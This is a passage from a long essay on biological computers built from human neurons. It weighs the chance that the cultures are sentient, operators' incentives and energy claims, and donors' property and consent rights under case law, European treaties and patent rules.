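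The Straits Times reports that 20 more units started running in Singapore on 16 July. They are housed at NUS Medicine, a medical school, which showed them to about 80 guests on 6 August (NUS Medicine, 2026). The school's partner is DayOne, a data centre operator, and NUS Medicine (2026) had earlier described the university site as a trial before a move into one of DayOne's commercial data centres. TechSpot, a technology site, reports that the project could grow in phases to 1,000 units, and ENTER.CO adds that this depends on regulatory approval and on tests of safety and efficiency.

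Published neuron counts conflict too. RTVI, a Russian-language broadcaster, notes that some outlets say each CL1 has about 800,000 neurons, while others say at least 200,000. IEEE Spectrum had already reported the higher number in 2025, and TechSpot interprets the lower one as the count for the current model. Both numbers exceed the neuron count of a zebrafish larva, so the ethical argument doesn't depend on which is right.

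The industry is still tiny. The two sites hold 140 machines between them, and Bloomberg's *Human Brain Cells Run New Data Centers in Singapore, Melbourne* (2026) puts the technology years or decades away from challenging mainstream chips. But Hon Weng Chong, the founder of Cortical Labs, calls the Singapore site a model he intends to "replicate and scale globally", so we should work out what a larger facility would mean.

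### A facility with 1,000 units

Suppose that someone builds a facility with 1,000 units and runs it all year. If a culture lasts six months, the operator gets through 2,000 of them annually. Let p be the probability that cultures of this type are sentient, h the harm to each one if they are, and N the number of cultures. Then

expected harm = p × h × N.

Nobody knows p, but if it were 0.1%, for illustration, the expected harm would be 0.001 × h × 2,000, or 2h. Running the facility for a year would then have the same expected harm as an act that was certain to harm two sentient cultures.

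The average is misleading, though, because there is almost no chance that exactly two of the cultures are sentient. The operator grows them all from the same kind of cell by the same method and keeps them in identical machines. Whatever made one sentient would presumably make the others sentient too. So there is a 99.9% chance that the facility harms no one and a 0.1% chance that it harms all 2,000.

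When the cultures are alike, adding more of them doesn't make it more likely that any of them suffers. An operator who goes from 20 units to 1,000 multiplies the harm by 50 if the tissue is sentient, but doesn't change the probability that it is. If each culture instead had an independent 0.1% chance of being sentient, the probability that at least one of 2,000 was sentient would be 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%, and a big enough facility would almost certainly contain one.

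Adding cultures doesn't make a larger mind either. IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) uses the higher neuron count to put the Singapore rack at 16 million neurons, about as many as a frog's brain. But a frog's neurons are connected in one brain, whereas the rack's are divided among 20 separate dishes.

Real cultures vary, and a facility might keep more than one type. If 1,900 of the 2,000 were simple cultures with p at 0.1%, and the other 100 were more elaborate ones with p at 2%, then with the same h for both, the simple ones would contribute 1.9h to the expected harm and the elaborate ones 2h. One culture in twenty would account for just over half of the total, so an outsider who wanted to reduce the risk should ask which types of culture the facility keeps before asking how many it has.

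If the harm comes from unpleasant signals, h depends on how long each culture spends receiving them. A better life-support system that kept each culture alive for a year would halve N and double h, leaving the expected harm unchanged. Longer lives would reduce the harm if dying is also bad for a culture but, as we saw, it is doubtful that death is bad for a being with only momentary feelings.

Scale makes it cheaper, per culture, to investigate whether the cultures are sentient. A good test on a few dozen cultures would tell the operator something about every culture of that type. The test would cost a company with 20 units about the same as one with 1,000, but the larger company's results would apply to about 50 times as much potential harm. As a company grows, it therefore loses the excuse that it is too small to afford the research.

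### Should anyone act on a probability of 0.1%?

Multiplying a small probability by a large number can give absurd results. Nick Bostrom illustrates this in "Pascal's Mugging" (2009), where an unarmed mugger asks Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for a huge reward the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him, but however improbable he thinks the promise is, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make accepting look like a good bet.

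The same calculation can be applied to small organisms. A packet of baker's yeast holds about a hundred billion cells. If we give each cell a one-in-a-billion chance of being sentient, the expected number of sentient cells in the packet is 100, compared with two sentient cultures in the imaginary facility. Unless we assume that a yeast cell could suffer far less than a culture, baking a loaf would, by this formula, be worse than running the facility for a year. Most people would reject the formula rather than stop baking bread.

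One response is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. In 1777 the Comte de Buffon suggested one in 10,000, roughly a healthy middle-aged man's chance of dying within a day, because such men don't worry about that risk. A 0.1% chance is above Buffon's threshold, so it would still count. People insure their homes against fire, which is about as likely as that in any one year, and no one considers them fanatical.

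Ignoring risks below a threshold also has an odd consequence here. Someone who ignored any risk below 1% could dismiss the facility, since the chance that it harms anyone is 0.1%. If the risks to each culture were independent, the chance of harming at least one would be 86%, and the same person would have to take it seriously. The expected harm is the same in both cases, so it is hard to see why a culture should get less protection because it resembles its neighbours.

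A more serious problem is that the 0.1% was invented. A defender of integrated information theory might put the probability that a culture has some experience close to 1, though the experience might not be one that could be bad for it. Someone who thinks that feeling requires a brainstem might say one in a million, which would reduce the expected harm to 0.002h. Birch's standard for a sentience candidate doesn't require a probability estimate or a threshold. Yeast fails it, and so do present cultures, though by less.

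This seems the right way to treat the formula. We can't use it to decide whether 1,000 units of today's flat cultures are acceptable, because the answer depends almost entirely on a number that nobody can measure. But it does show that the same doubt about the tissue matters more as a company grows, and that changing the tissue can matter more than changing the scale. Cheap precautions make sense even if the tissue is unlikely to be conscious, but closing the facility would need better evidence.

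### What customers pay for

Customers want more capable tissue than today's. Science News' *Clumps of mouse brain cells can learn to play a virtual game* describes organoids that practised for 15 minutes at a time and needed retraining after each 45-minute break. David Haussler, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, suggests that assembloids, in which one organoid learns while another supplies dopamine, might retain the skill. This is a sensible next step for an engineer, but it would also give the tissue a crude version of a circuit that motivates animals, and a better memory would help move it up Boyd's scale towards the insects.

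Some commercial pressure favours small cultures over large ones. Cortical Labs is working on what it calls Bioengineered Intelligence units, which DataCentreNews UK describes as small and highly organised cultures. A small circuit that its designers understand might be a better product than a large lump of tissue, and might also be less likely to feel anything.

A team at the University of Nebraska has trained a CL1 to play the racing game Mario Kart using reservoir computing. In this method, the tissue only transforms incoming signals into complicated patterns, and software learns to read them. According to Al Bayan, this cut the training from days to minutes. Customers who use the method need tissue that responds the same way every time, because if the tissue kept learning, its responses would drift away from what the software had learned to read. The market may therefore favour tissue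 that learns little, but we can't rely on that.

### Would a company want to know?

A company that found signs of suffering in its product would have to redesign it, stop selling it, or keep selling it despite the evidence, whereas convincing evidence that the product does not suffer would reassure customers. The company therefore has a reason to choose the tests least likely to detect suffering.

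*Brain farming*, a pseudonymous post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Cortical Labs of something close to this. It complains that the company has not committed to stopping sales of its cultures if they turn out to suffer. It also quotes Kagan, who thinks the cultures are very unlikely to become conscious but says that if they did, people would have to decide whether testing on them was right, as they do with animals: "We eat animals, many of us, with very little worry, but it's justifiable."

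The quotation is less damning than the post suggests, because Kagan treats the ethics of such testing as something to decide and doesn't say that the company would carry on regardless. But the comparison with animals isn't very reassuring. In many countries a laboratory needs permission to experiment on a mouse and has to justify the harm, while someone who rents a culture from FinalSpark to play a game doesn't have to state their purpose. According to Punto Informatico's *Data center usa neuroni umani per l'AI*, Cortical Labs requires its customers to get ethics approval before using a CL1, but it isn't obvious how that works for someone who signs up alone with a credit card.

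Spichak reports that both companies work with bioethicists. Thomas Hartung, who works on biological computing at Johns Hopkins University, has an ethicist attend all his laboratory's meetings. An ethicist can raise a problem early, but one whom the company pays may find it hard to recommend closing the business.

Open rental is probably a better safeguard against wilful ignorance. FinalSpark's platform can already deliver both electrical pulses and dopamine, so an independent scientist could pay $1,000 and try the kind of trade-off test that the goldfish experiments suggest. Even if the company did not want the answer, it would only have to accept the booking and let the scientist publish.

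### Upkeep and advertising

The operator of a facility has a financial reason to keep the cells alive and working, but none to do more. *Melbourne biotech launches cloud service powered by living neurons* relays Chong's statement to The Register that his staff remove the fluid every 24 hours because the cells use up its oxygen and glucose. ENTER.CO reports a feeding every three days for the Singapore rack. The difference may reflect a better fluid or two different procedures. With 1,000 units, daily changes add up to 365,000 a year and changes every three days to about 122,000, so a company would save a lot of work by finding the longest interval the cells tolerate, which it would judge by how well they perform.

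Rest would be expensive too. At $300 a week each, 1,000 units that are never idle bring in $15.6 million a year. Giving each culture one day off a week would cost about $2.2 million of that. The money would be wasted if the cells feel nothing, and an operator who is certain to lose money but unsure whether rest helps the cells will usually keep them running.

A company gains by making the cells sound like a brain in its advertising and like a component when someone asks about ethics. Cortical Labs' *Introducing the CL1* tells customers that the neurons are "raised in a simulation" and invites them to "connect directly to the brain". Yet Kagan says there is no evidence that such neurons experience anything. Both messages could be true, since tissue might learn like a brain without experiencing anything. But customers who remember only the advertisement will overestimate the tissue, and those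 who remember only Kagan's statement may never ask whether a later version is different.

Partners and newspapers add to the confusion. NUS Medicine says that biological computing harnesses "brain-like organoids", but the CL1's neurons are spread across a flat chip. Al Bayan reports that the Mario Kart cultures kept their skill after training on other tasks, under a subheading about brain cells that don't forget what they have learned. The follow-up experiment is unpublished, and in reservoir computing the skill may be mostly in the software. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics notes that critics have called some communication about neural organoids misleading, including claims that exaggerate how likely the organoids are to become sentient. Such exaggeration attracts attention to a company as well as criticism, so it may be deliberate.

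### How a small industry becomes hard to limit

David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that when a technology is new, a society can easily change course but doesn't know what harm to expect. By the time it knows, so many people depend on the technology that changing course is hard. *Brain farming* makes the same point about biological computers and urges governments to act before the industry has powerful interests to defend.

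Some of those interests are already forming. The Australian government has granted Cortical Labs A$245,000. The investment firm Gobi Partners announced funding through a scheme backed by the Malaysian state investor Khazanah Nasional, with engineering and manufacturing facilities planned for Malaysia and skilled jobs to follow. Cortical Labs' *Cortical Cloud* promises uses "from customer service to security protocols". If even a few of these succeed, anyone proposing a limit ten years from now will have to justify its effects on factories, pensions and bank fraud detection.

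For now, customers depend little on commercial neural cultures. The 40 or so customers could go back to silicon or to growing their own cultures without much trouble. The kind of customer matters as well as the number. A company that used cultures for customer service would lose little by switching, but a laboratory halfway through a long drug study could lose years of comparable data. That is a reason to settle the terms of use before such studies begin.

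### Is this like factory farming?

*Brain farming* takes its title from the comparison with intensive farming. It predicts that companies willing to exploit conscious tissue would undercut those that refused, until suffering became routine and invisible.

Farming shows why an operator can't rely on output as a sign of wellbeing. Modern dairy cows give far more milk than their ancestors did, but they are also more prone to lameness and infected udders. Farmers selected for milk without intending to hurt the cows, whose discomfort cost them less than the extra milk earned. A company that selected cultures for speed or accuracy could do similar harm without noticing, since a culture can't show visible signs such as a limp.

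The comparison with livestock farming fails on the most important point, whether anyone suffers. Hardly any scientist doubts that a cow can feel pain, while present cultures probably feel nothing. One shed of broiler chickens often holds more than 20,000 birds. If the chance that a culture can suffer (p) is 0.1%, and the harm to each culture or bird is equal, it would take 20 million cultures to match the expected harm to 20,000 birds. An hour spent on reducing suffering is therefore better spent on chickens than on cultures.

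Another difference is that people have eaten meat since before there were farms, and many dislike the substitutes. Nobody has a traditional attachment to computing with neurons, and conventional computers are already better at most tasks. That ought to make restraint easier if it ever becomes necessary.

Engineers might also be able to remove the capacity to feel, but farming gives some reason to doubt that they would. Adam Shriver proposed in "Knocking Out Pain in Livestock" (2009) that genetic engineers should produce farm animals that mind pain less. The idea has had no commercial success, perhaps because it would cost money and wouldn't produce more meat. A company will remove a capacity for suffering if doing so improves the product or if somebody requires it to.

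### What commerce has done for the science

Before companies sold finished machines, each laboratory had to build its own equipment, and a result might depend on a quirk of the wiring. Martin Schottlender, of the Dresden University of Technology, says in Al Bayan that the commercial devices open the field to many more scientists. Large fleets also make new experiments possible. Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues needed more than 4,000 hours of interaction in the Honda study, *Embodied Neurocomputation* (2026, since accepted by the NeurIPS conference), to find 12 combinations of signals that reliably produced learning. On one machine that would have taken about 167 days without a break, almost the whole life of a culture.

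However, the cells can still vary even if the box that holds them is standard, and a remote customer can't look at them under a microscope. Hartung thinks cloud access is good for getting to know the systems, but that scientists still need to run systematic experiments in person.

Open access has clearer benefits. A student with an idea can try it for a few hundred dollars instead of $35,000, and Jacobs reports that the code for the Doom demonstration is public. FinalSpark streams its organoids' activity day and night for anyone to watch, according to Scientific American. Such openness lets outsiders check the companies' claims about learning. But open access also lets in people whose plans nobody has examined, so its benefit depends partly on how much harm a customer could do.

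The strongest moral argument for commerce is that it could spare animals. Cortical Labs advertises the CL1 as an "ethically superior alternative to animal testing". In *World's first computer that combines human brain with silicon now available*, Ware quotes Silvia Velasco, a stem cell researcher who did not help develop the CL1. Velasco calls worries about such systems unfounded for now and thinks it would be a missed opportunity not to use something that might help cure brain diseases.

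The formula supports this argument. Mice can certainly suffer, so an experiment that harms three of them has an expected harm of three mice. At p = 0.1%, running the 1,000-unit facility for a year has an expected harm of two cultures. If a mouse and a culture suffered equally, sparing three mice a year would be enough to justify the facility by this formula.

There is little evidence, though, that it would spare any animals. Spichak reports that scientists already use these platforms to see how experimental drugs affect learning in organoids, but none of the companies has published a count of animals saved. A layer of neurons can't show what a drug does to the liver, so a laboratory may still test the drug on mice after testing it on the culture. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics also reports a concern that transplanting organoids into animals' brains could increase demand for laboratory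 animals. This defence applies only to units that replace animals, which excludes a culture used to play Doom.

### Does it save energy?

The companies' main public argument is about electricity. Stan (2026), in *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating*, reports that Cortical Labs puts a CL1 at about 25 watts and a full rack at 800 to 1,000. DataCentreNews UK gives similar figures: 600 watts for 20 units, or 30 watts each, which would be 900 for a full rack of 30. In 2025, Data Center Dynamics attributed 850 to 1,000 watts to a single unit, which was almost certainly the figure for a rack. Punto Informatico repeated the mistake and used it to calculate 20 kilowatts for the Singapore site. The survey by Schottlender and colleagues, which puts one CL1 at just under a kilowatt, seems to contain the same error.

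Some of the comparisons are less reliable than the figures. Chong has said that a CL1 uses less energy than a handheld calculator, but a calculator can run for years on a small battery that a CL1, at 30 watts, would drain within minutes. Capital Brief's *Cortical Labs launches first human brain cell data centre* compares the CL1 with a graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most artificial intelligence, and puts the processor's power use at "up to 6,000 watts". ENTER.CO gives up to 700 watts for one such chip, Nvidia's H100, so the larger figure may describe a server with eight of them.

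Even correct wattages don't show that a CL1 saves energy, because the energy a task takes is power multiplied by time. If an H100 at 700 watts finishes a job in one second, a CL1 at 30 watts has to finish the same job within about 23 seconds to use less energy.

No one has published the data needed to complete the comparison. IO+ notes that there are no benchmarks for the Singapore rack, and Stan points out that its announcement contained no energy figures. The best cultures in the Honda study beat computer programs that had the same number of interactions with the simulated world. This suggests that the cultures can learn from less experience, but it doesn't show that they used less electricity, and the programs' task was simple enough for a laptop to handle easily. Chong accepts that silicon is much better at the fast, exact calculations behind systems such as ChatGPT. He sees a role for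 neurons where data are scarce, as in training humanoid robots.

The claim rests on an argument from the human brain, which does remarkable things on 20 watts. Feng Guo, who computes with organoids at Indiana University Bloomington, finds this argument decisive, according to Scientific American. But the brain shares those 20 watts among some 86 billion neurons, or about a quarter of a billionth of a watt each. A CL1 uses 30 watts for at most 800,000 neurons, which is roughly 160,000 times as much per neuron, or over 600,000 times as much if it holds only 200,000. Nearly all of that power must go to the electronics and life support, and the 30 watts doesn't include the power used by the laboratory that grows the cells for months beforehand.

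Energy use per neuron could fall a great deal, since a pump and a heater that serve 800,000 neurons could probably serve many more. But this gives operators a reason to put more neurons in each machine and connect them more like a brain. The energy savings that would best justify the industry may therefore require the kind of tissue that is most likely to be sentient.

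## Who owns the cells and the computer made from them, and what are donors owed?

Ownership lets an operator pack more neurons into a machine, run them without a break and throw them away. According to Medical Xpress' *Legal challenges in human brain organoid research and its applications* (2024), the law currently treats brain organoids as property, like other material derived from the human body. Some scholars would give a different status to tissue that might be sentient. Even under present law, several people can hold different rights over the same cells, and the donor usually holds none.

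### Property as a bundle of rights

Lawyers often describe ownership as a bundle of separate rights. The ones that matter most for a neural culture are the rights to possess, use, sell and destroy it, and to exclude other people from it. An owner can hand over some rights and keep the rest. For example, a landlord who lets a flat gives the tenant possession and the right to keep others out, but can still sell the flat.

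An ordinary sale and an ordinary rental would divide the rights over a culture roughly as follows, though a contract can change most of them.

| Right | Buyer of a machine with a culture in it | Cloud customer | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possess | Yes | No | Only the units it keeps |
| Use | Yes | Yes, through the software and for the time paid for | Only the units it keeps |
| Sell | The machine, yes; the cells, only if the supplier allows it | No | Yes, until it has sold them |
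| Exclude others | Yes, from its own unit | Only if the contract promises sole use | Yes, from its own units, and a patent may also let it stop rivals from making similar ones |
| Destroy | Yes | No, though its signals might damage the cells | Only the units it keeps |

The buyer's rights over the cells are worth less than they seem. The culture dies within about six months, and the buyer can't grow another from it because neurons don't divide. Whoever holds the stem cell line controls the supply, and suppliers of cell lines commonly forbid customers to pass the cells on.

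A cloud customer pays for a service and owns no part of the culture. If a culture could suffer, the customer and the owner would share the blame for any suffering the signals caused, because the customer chooses the signals and the owner can refuse them.

### The rule against property in the body

Donors' lack of a say has a long history. English judges traditionally held that nobody could own a human body, and lawyers usually trace the rule to Haynes's Case (1614), about a man who dug up four corpses and stole their burial sheets. The judges decided that the sheets still belonged to whoever had owned them before the funerals, since a corpse can't own anything. Later writers misread this as a ruling that nobody can own a corpse.

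The main exception comes from Australia. In *Doodeward v Spence* (1908), the High Court ordered the police to return a stillborn baby with two heads, which they had seized from its latest owner while he was exhibiting it for money. A doctor had preserved the body in a jar some forty years earlier. Chief Justice Griffith reasoned that someone who lawfully applies work or skill to part of a body can gain a right to keep it. English judges used the same exception in *R v Kelly* (1998) to uphold the theft convictions of a sculptor and a technician who had taken anatomical specimens from the Royal College of Surgeons.

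The exception in *Doodeward* fits neural cultures well, because growing neurons from a donor's skin or blood takes far more skill than preserving a specimen in spirits. *Doodeward* is also a decision of the highest court in Australia, where Cortical Labs has its headquarters. But the exception benefits the laboratory and not the donor, who did no work on the cells. A company can therefore own neurons grown from skin that the donor may never have owned.

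### John Moore's spleen

The greatest obstacle for a donor who wants a share of the profits is *Moore v. Regents of University of California* (Panelli, 1990), the majority opinion in a case about a leukaemia patient. In 1976, John Moore's doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, removed his spleen. The operation was sound treatment, but the doctor had arranged beforehand to use parts of the spleen for research. For seven years afterwards, he had Moore travel from Seattle to give further samples, without telling him that his cells were being used to develop a valuable cell line. The university patented the line, and a biotechnology company agreed to pay the university and the doctor at least $330,000 over three years and gave the doctor rights to 75,000 shares.

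Moore sued for conversion, which means using someone else's property as if it were one's own. Conversion doesn't require bad intentions, so if Moore had owned the cells, every laboratory that later used them might have owed him money. The majority rejected the claim. They found no precedent for it and pointed to a California statute that requires people to dispose of excised tissue safely after scientific use. They also thought the patented cell line was different from the cells in Moore's body, and they feared that researchers would stop sharing cells if each sample might bring a lawsuit.

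Moore did win on disclosure. The court held that a doctor seeking a patient's consent to treatment must disclose any research or financial interest that might affect his medical judgement. Moore could therefore sue his doctor for hiding those interests, but not the companies for using his cells.

Stanley Mosk, a dissenting justice of the Supreme Court of California, answered the point about precedent by saying that courts can develop the common law without waiting for the legislature or another court. He also doubted that "scientific use" in the statute included commercial exploitation. Another justice, Broussard, thought Moore's case very unusual because Moore's doctor allegedly knew beforehand that the cells were valuable. Researchers ordinarily discover what a donated cell is worth only after the patient has agreed to its use. Broussard also noted that the university could have sued for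 conversion if a rival had stolen the cells from its laboratory, even though Moore could not.

The majority's argument that the cell line differed from Moore's own cells seems weak to me. A thief who turns stolen grapes into wine has made something new, but he still owes the farmer for the grapes. The worry about research is stronger, especially for stem cells, which laboratories copy and send worldwide. But it better supports limiting whom a donor can sue than denying that she ever owned anything.

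Under *Moore*, a Californian whose blood cells ended up in a rented computer couldn't reclaim the culture or sue the company for conversion. If her doctor took the sample while planning to sell it to that company, he would have to tell her. A company that later bought the stem cells from a supplier would have no such duty, because it never treated her.

Donors who give tissue knowingly have done no better. In *Washington University v. Catalona* (2007), a surgeon who was moving to another university asked his former patients to let him take their prostate samples, and about 6,000 agreed. A federal appeals court ruled that the men had given the samples to Washington University and couldn't redirect the gift. Their consent forms allowed them to withdraw from the research, but the court didn't think this entitled them to move their samples elsewhere.

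### The thawed sperm

The Court of Appeal decided the other way in *Yearworth and others v North Bristol NHS Trust* (2009). Six men had stored sperm at a hospital before cancer treatment that might make them infertile. In 2003 the liquid nitrogen ran low, the sperm thawed, and the men sued the hospital. The court held that the loss wasn't a personal injury, because the sperm was no longer part of anyone's body, but that the men owned the sperm for the purposes of a negligence claim. It also held that the hospital was a bailee, someone who looks after another person's goods and must take proper care of them.

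The judges reasoned that the men had produced the sperm with their own bodies, for their own later use. Statute limited the men's control over it, but they could insist on its destruction, and nobody else had any right to use it. The judges could have relied on the exception for work and skill, because hospital staff had frozen the sperm, but they thought that exception illogical and didn't want the law to rest on it.

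*Yearworth* shows that a person can own cells after they leave the body, which *Moore* had made doubtful, at least in California. But the decision helps only some donors, because the six men had stored their sperm for their own use, whereas a research donor normally gives her cells away. It would be more useful to someone who paid a company to bank her stem cells for her own future treatment and then found that the company had grown neurons from them and rented them out. She could argue, as the six men did, that she owned the cells and the company was only keeping them for her.

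### The lawsuits over Henrietta Lacks's cells

In 1951, doctors at Johns Hopkins Hospital took cells from Henrietta Lacks's tumour without her knowledge. She died of cancer later that year. The cells, known as HeLa, were the first human cells to multiply indefinitely in a laboratory. WTOP News' *Novartis settles with Henrietta Lacks’ estate over use of her ‘stolen’ cells* (2026) reports that Johns Hopkins says it never sold or profited from the cell lines, but that many companies have patented ways of using them. Meanwhile, some members of her family had chronic illnesses and no health insurance.

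Henrietta Lacks's estate has sued several companies for unjust enrichment, the legal claim that someone has received a benefit that it would be unfair to keep without paying. One of them, Ultragenyx, uses HeLa cells to develop gene therapies. According to ABA Journal's *Judge allows unjust enrichment suit for use of cancer patient's 'immortal' cells*, Maryland law required the estate to allege that Lacks conferred a benefit on the company, that the company knew about it, and that keeping it without payment would be unfair. In May 2024 Judge Deborah Boardman found that the estate had alleged all three and let the case continue. She also refused, at that stage, to dismiss it as filed too late.

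The estate has settled with the other three companies. It reached agreements with Thermo Fisher in 2023 and Novartis in February 2026, and *Viatris Settles Lawsuit Over Use of Maryland Woman's Cells in Drug Research* (Brittain, 2026) reports that the estate ended its case against Viatris in March 2026. In that case, the estate sought the company's profits from commercialising the cells and a court order to stop it using them without the family's permission. The order would have given the family something close to an owner's right to exclude others. All three settlements are confidential, according to the estate's law firm, Seeger Weiss, which lists the Ultragenyx case as still active.

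Settlements don't bind other courts, and a judge who lets a claim proceed hasn't decided that it is right. But the litigation has shown that a family can get a company to settle without first proving ownership of the cells. A donor whose cells were used in a biological computer would find unfairness the hardest part to prove, because the company would reply that, unlike Lacks, she gave the tissue willingly. She would then have to argue that she gave it for medicine and the company used it for something else, so much would depend on the wording of her consent form.

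### Financial gain from the body

Article 21 of the Oviedo Convention, a 1997 Council of Europe treaty on human rights and biomedicine, says that the human body and its parts "shall not, as such, give rise to financial gain". Without the words "as such", this would make the CL1 illegal. The treaty's explanatory report says that neither donors nor anyone else may sell the tissue itself, but laboratories may charge reasonably for work such as testing, culturing and storing it. The report gives the example of a medical device containing human tissue, which a company may sell if the tissue has gone through a manufacturing process and isn't sold as such.

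The same reasoning seems to apply to a computer with neurons in it, although it isn't a medical device, because most of the price covers electronics, life support and months of skilled work. Selling bare cultures for much more than they cost to grow would be harder to defend. Renting them out is probably safer for the company, since it keeps the tissue. The question has practical importance for FinalSpark because Switzerland, where it is based, has ratified the Convention. Australia, Singapore and the United States are not parties to it.

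Under Article 21, the company can earn money from its work on the cells, while the donor can accept compensation for her expenses and lost time but not payment for the cells. The usual justification is that poor people would otherwise feel pressure to sell parts of themselves. That is a serious worry with kidneys, but much less so with a few millilitres of blood.

Article 22 may be more useful to donors. It allows a body part removed during an intervention to be used for a different purpose only after appropriate information and consent procedures. A hospital that kept a piece of skin from an operation therefore couldn't send it to a computer company without following those procedures.

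### What can a company patent?

Owning a culture gives the owner rights over one dish of cells. A patent lets its holder stop everyone else from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time, usually twenty years. A company could therefore own every culture in its building and still infringe a rival's patent on the method it uses to train them.

Article 5 of the European Union's Directive 98/44/EC, on biotechnological inventions, forbids patents on the human body at any stage of its development and on the mere discovery of one of its elements. It allows patents on an element isolated from the body or produced by a technical process, even if the element is identical to the natural one. Neurons grown from stem cells are fairly clearly patentable under this rule if they meet the ordinary requirements of being new, inventive and useful.

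Article 6 bars patents on inventions whose commercial use would be contrary to public policy or morality, including industrial or commercial uses of human embryos. The leading case concerns a patent held by Oliver Brüstle, a German neuroscientist, on a way of making precursors of neurons from embryonic stem cells. Greenpeace challenged the patent, and in *Brüstle v Greenpeace* (2011) the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an invention is unpatentable if making it requires the prior destruction of human embryos. Three years later, in *International Stem Cell Corporation*, the same court held that an unfertilised egg stimulated to divide isn't an embryo if it lacks the inherent capacity to develop into a human being. Neurons made from adult skin or blood avoid the first ruling because no one destroys an embryo to make them, and an organoid would presumably not count as an embryo under the second.

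The Directive also forbids patents on genetically altered animals when the alteration is likely to make them suffer without any substantial medical benefit. Suffering is therefore already a reason to refuse a patent in European law. But that clause covers only animals, so it wouldn't apply to a culture of human neurons even if somebody showed that it was in pain.

The Directive gives donors little. Its preamble says that if an invention is based on a person's tissue, that person must have had the opportunity to give free and informed consent. The Netherlands challenged the Directive, partly because it did so little for donors. The Court of Justice replied in 2001 that other laws governed consent to the use of tissue and that the Directive dealt only with granting patents.

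In the United States, the America Invents Act (2011) bars any patent on a claim "directed to or encompassing a human organism". Congress didn't define "organism". The bar covers embryos and fetuses, but a flat layer of neurons is no more an organism than a piece of skin is, and the same is probably true of today's organoids. Companies face a more immediate obstacle in *Association for Molecular Pathology v. Myriad Genetics* (2013), where the Supreme Court held that nobody can patent a natural piece of DNA merely by isolating it. By the same logic, a company might fail to patent a neuron identical to a natural one, but it could still seek a patent on an engineered tissue, a chip or a training method.

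Neither set of rules stops anyone from making, owning or renting out neural tissue. A ban on patenting sentient organoids would do little for someone who thinks they shouldn't be property, because their owners could still use, sell or destroy them.

### Who owns what the computer produces?

Iyer, in *Is OI the New AI?*, asks whether a donor could claim a creative work made by a computer that runs on neurons with the donor's genes. The donor almost certainly could not, because American copyright law requires a human author. Sharing genes with the neurons doesn't make someone the author of their output, just as having practically the same genes as an identical twin doesn't give someone a claim on the twin's novels.

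Disputes among the companies and laboratories involved are more likely. Hartung, Morales Pantoja and Smirnova (2024), in *Brain organoids and organoid intelligence*, ask who would own a system that combines the work of several institutions with proprietary technology. One organisation might supply the stem cells, another the chip and a third the training program. If a customer's program trained the culture but the operator owned the cells, the customer couldn't take away what the culture had learned. Copyright law won't settle this, so the two would do well to address it in their contract.

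### Did the donors agree to this?

Property law gives donors so little that their main protection is consent. Many laboratories use stem cells from people who gave broad consent, which is agreement to a wide range of unspecified future uses. In July 2026 a group of researchers argued in Nature that this may not be enough for biological computing. Exame's *Células cerebrais humanas podem virar computadores* (2026) reports their complaint that consent forms rarely mention computing, engineering or commercial technology development. Someone who donates tissue for cancer research may never imagine that it could become part of a computer.

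If a consent form permits "biomedical research" and a company uses the cells to play Doom, the company has arguably exceeded the donor's permission, however broad it was. The argument also concerns motive, since people often give tissue for free to help the sick and might refuse to do the same for a computer company.

The researchers compare this with what happened to the Havasupai, a Native American tribe in Arizona. Members gave blood in the 1990s for research on diabetes and later discovered that scientists had also used it to study mental illness and the tribe's ancestry. The ancestry research was especially hurtful because it contradicted the tribe's account of its origins. Arizona State University settled the dispute in 2010 by paying 41 members a total of $700,000 and returning the blood. The research had not physically harmed the donors, and the settlement mostly gave them back control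 over their blood.

Broad consent covers some uses that would surprise a donor, as its defenders could point out, but she can still object to a use far outside what she could reasonably have expected. Whether computing is such a use depends on what donors think and on how close the work is to medicine. Testing an epilepsy drug on a culture that plays Pong is medical research by any reasonable definition, but using a culture to answer customer service enquiries is not.

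Many consent forms mention commercial use, so that alone isn't the problem. The US rules for federally supported research require scientists to tell donors, where relevant, that others may profit from their samples and whether the donors will get a share. But a donor who reads this probably thinks of a drug company, not a computer made from their cells.

Henry Greely, a Stanford law professor, says in Undark's *As Brain Organoid Science Grows More Complex, So Do the Questions* (2026) that controversial research needs "something more than just a blanket consent". He admits there is no great wave of donors complaining about the misuse of their cells, but worries that one may come. The lack of complaints isn't very reassuring, since donors can't object to a use they don't know about. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics likewise thinks public concern about neural organoids makes it important for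 broad consent to be sufficiently informed.

### What donors and the public think

*Human brain organoids and stakeholders' attitudes*, by Inarimori, Kataoka and colleagues, reviews 13 studies of what people think about research on brain organoids. The studies range from focus groups with 19 Dutch patients to Evans's survey of 2,095 Americans, and all found broad but qualified support. The review concludes that people worry more about practical matters such as consent and commercialisation than about consciousness.

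The best evidence for this conclusion is a survey of 326 people in Japan, who were more worried about the commercialisation of organoids than about organoids being conscious. "Unanticipated risks" ranked first among their concerns, followed by commercialisation, reproductive cloning and consciousness.

The ranking is somewhat unclear because "unanticipated risks" was a broad category that included what organoids might experience, so some people may have expressed worries about consciousness there. Two of the interview studies, with 28 people in the Netherlands and 60 in the United States, also found consciousness among the main concerns. How strongly people worry about something is also a poor guide to its importance. Commercialisation is already happening and easy to picture, while few people have thought about whether a ball of cells could feel pain.

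The studies have produced conflicting results about how much consciousness matters to the public. It made no difference in Evans's survey, but in an online experiment with 357 people, Ota and colleagues found that the potential for pain or visual experience affected moral judgements. The researchers excluded about a quarter of participants because they failed a test of whether they understood the scenarios. Surveys without such a test may include many people who misunderstood the question.

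Opinions on broad consent differ too. In a Japanese survey, also of 326 people, 36% disapproved of broad consent when they learned that researchers might use their cells to make brain organoids, and another 37% said it depended on the circumstances, leaving about 27% who might have accepted it without conditions. People who disapproved wanted an explanation beforehand and a say in later uses, or distrusted researchers and institutions. Participants in a study of 67 American donors and parents of child donors generally accepted broad consent. However, they were asked about health research, and they were probably more trusting than average because they had already given tissue.

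Scientists share some of these concerns. Organoid researchers told interviewers that they worried mainly about donors' consent and communication with the public. In a survey of 184 researchers at a conference in China, respondents preferred "consent for governance" to broad consent. Under consent for governance, donors approve the rules and oversight of the research instead of each study.

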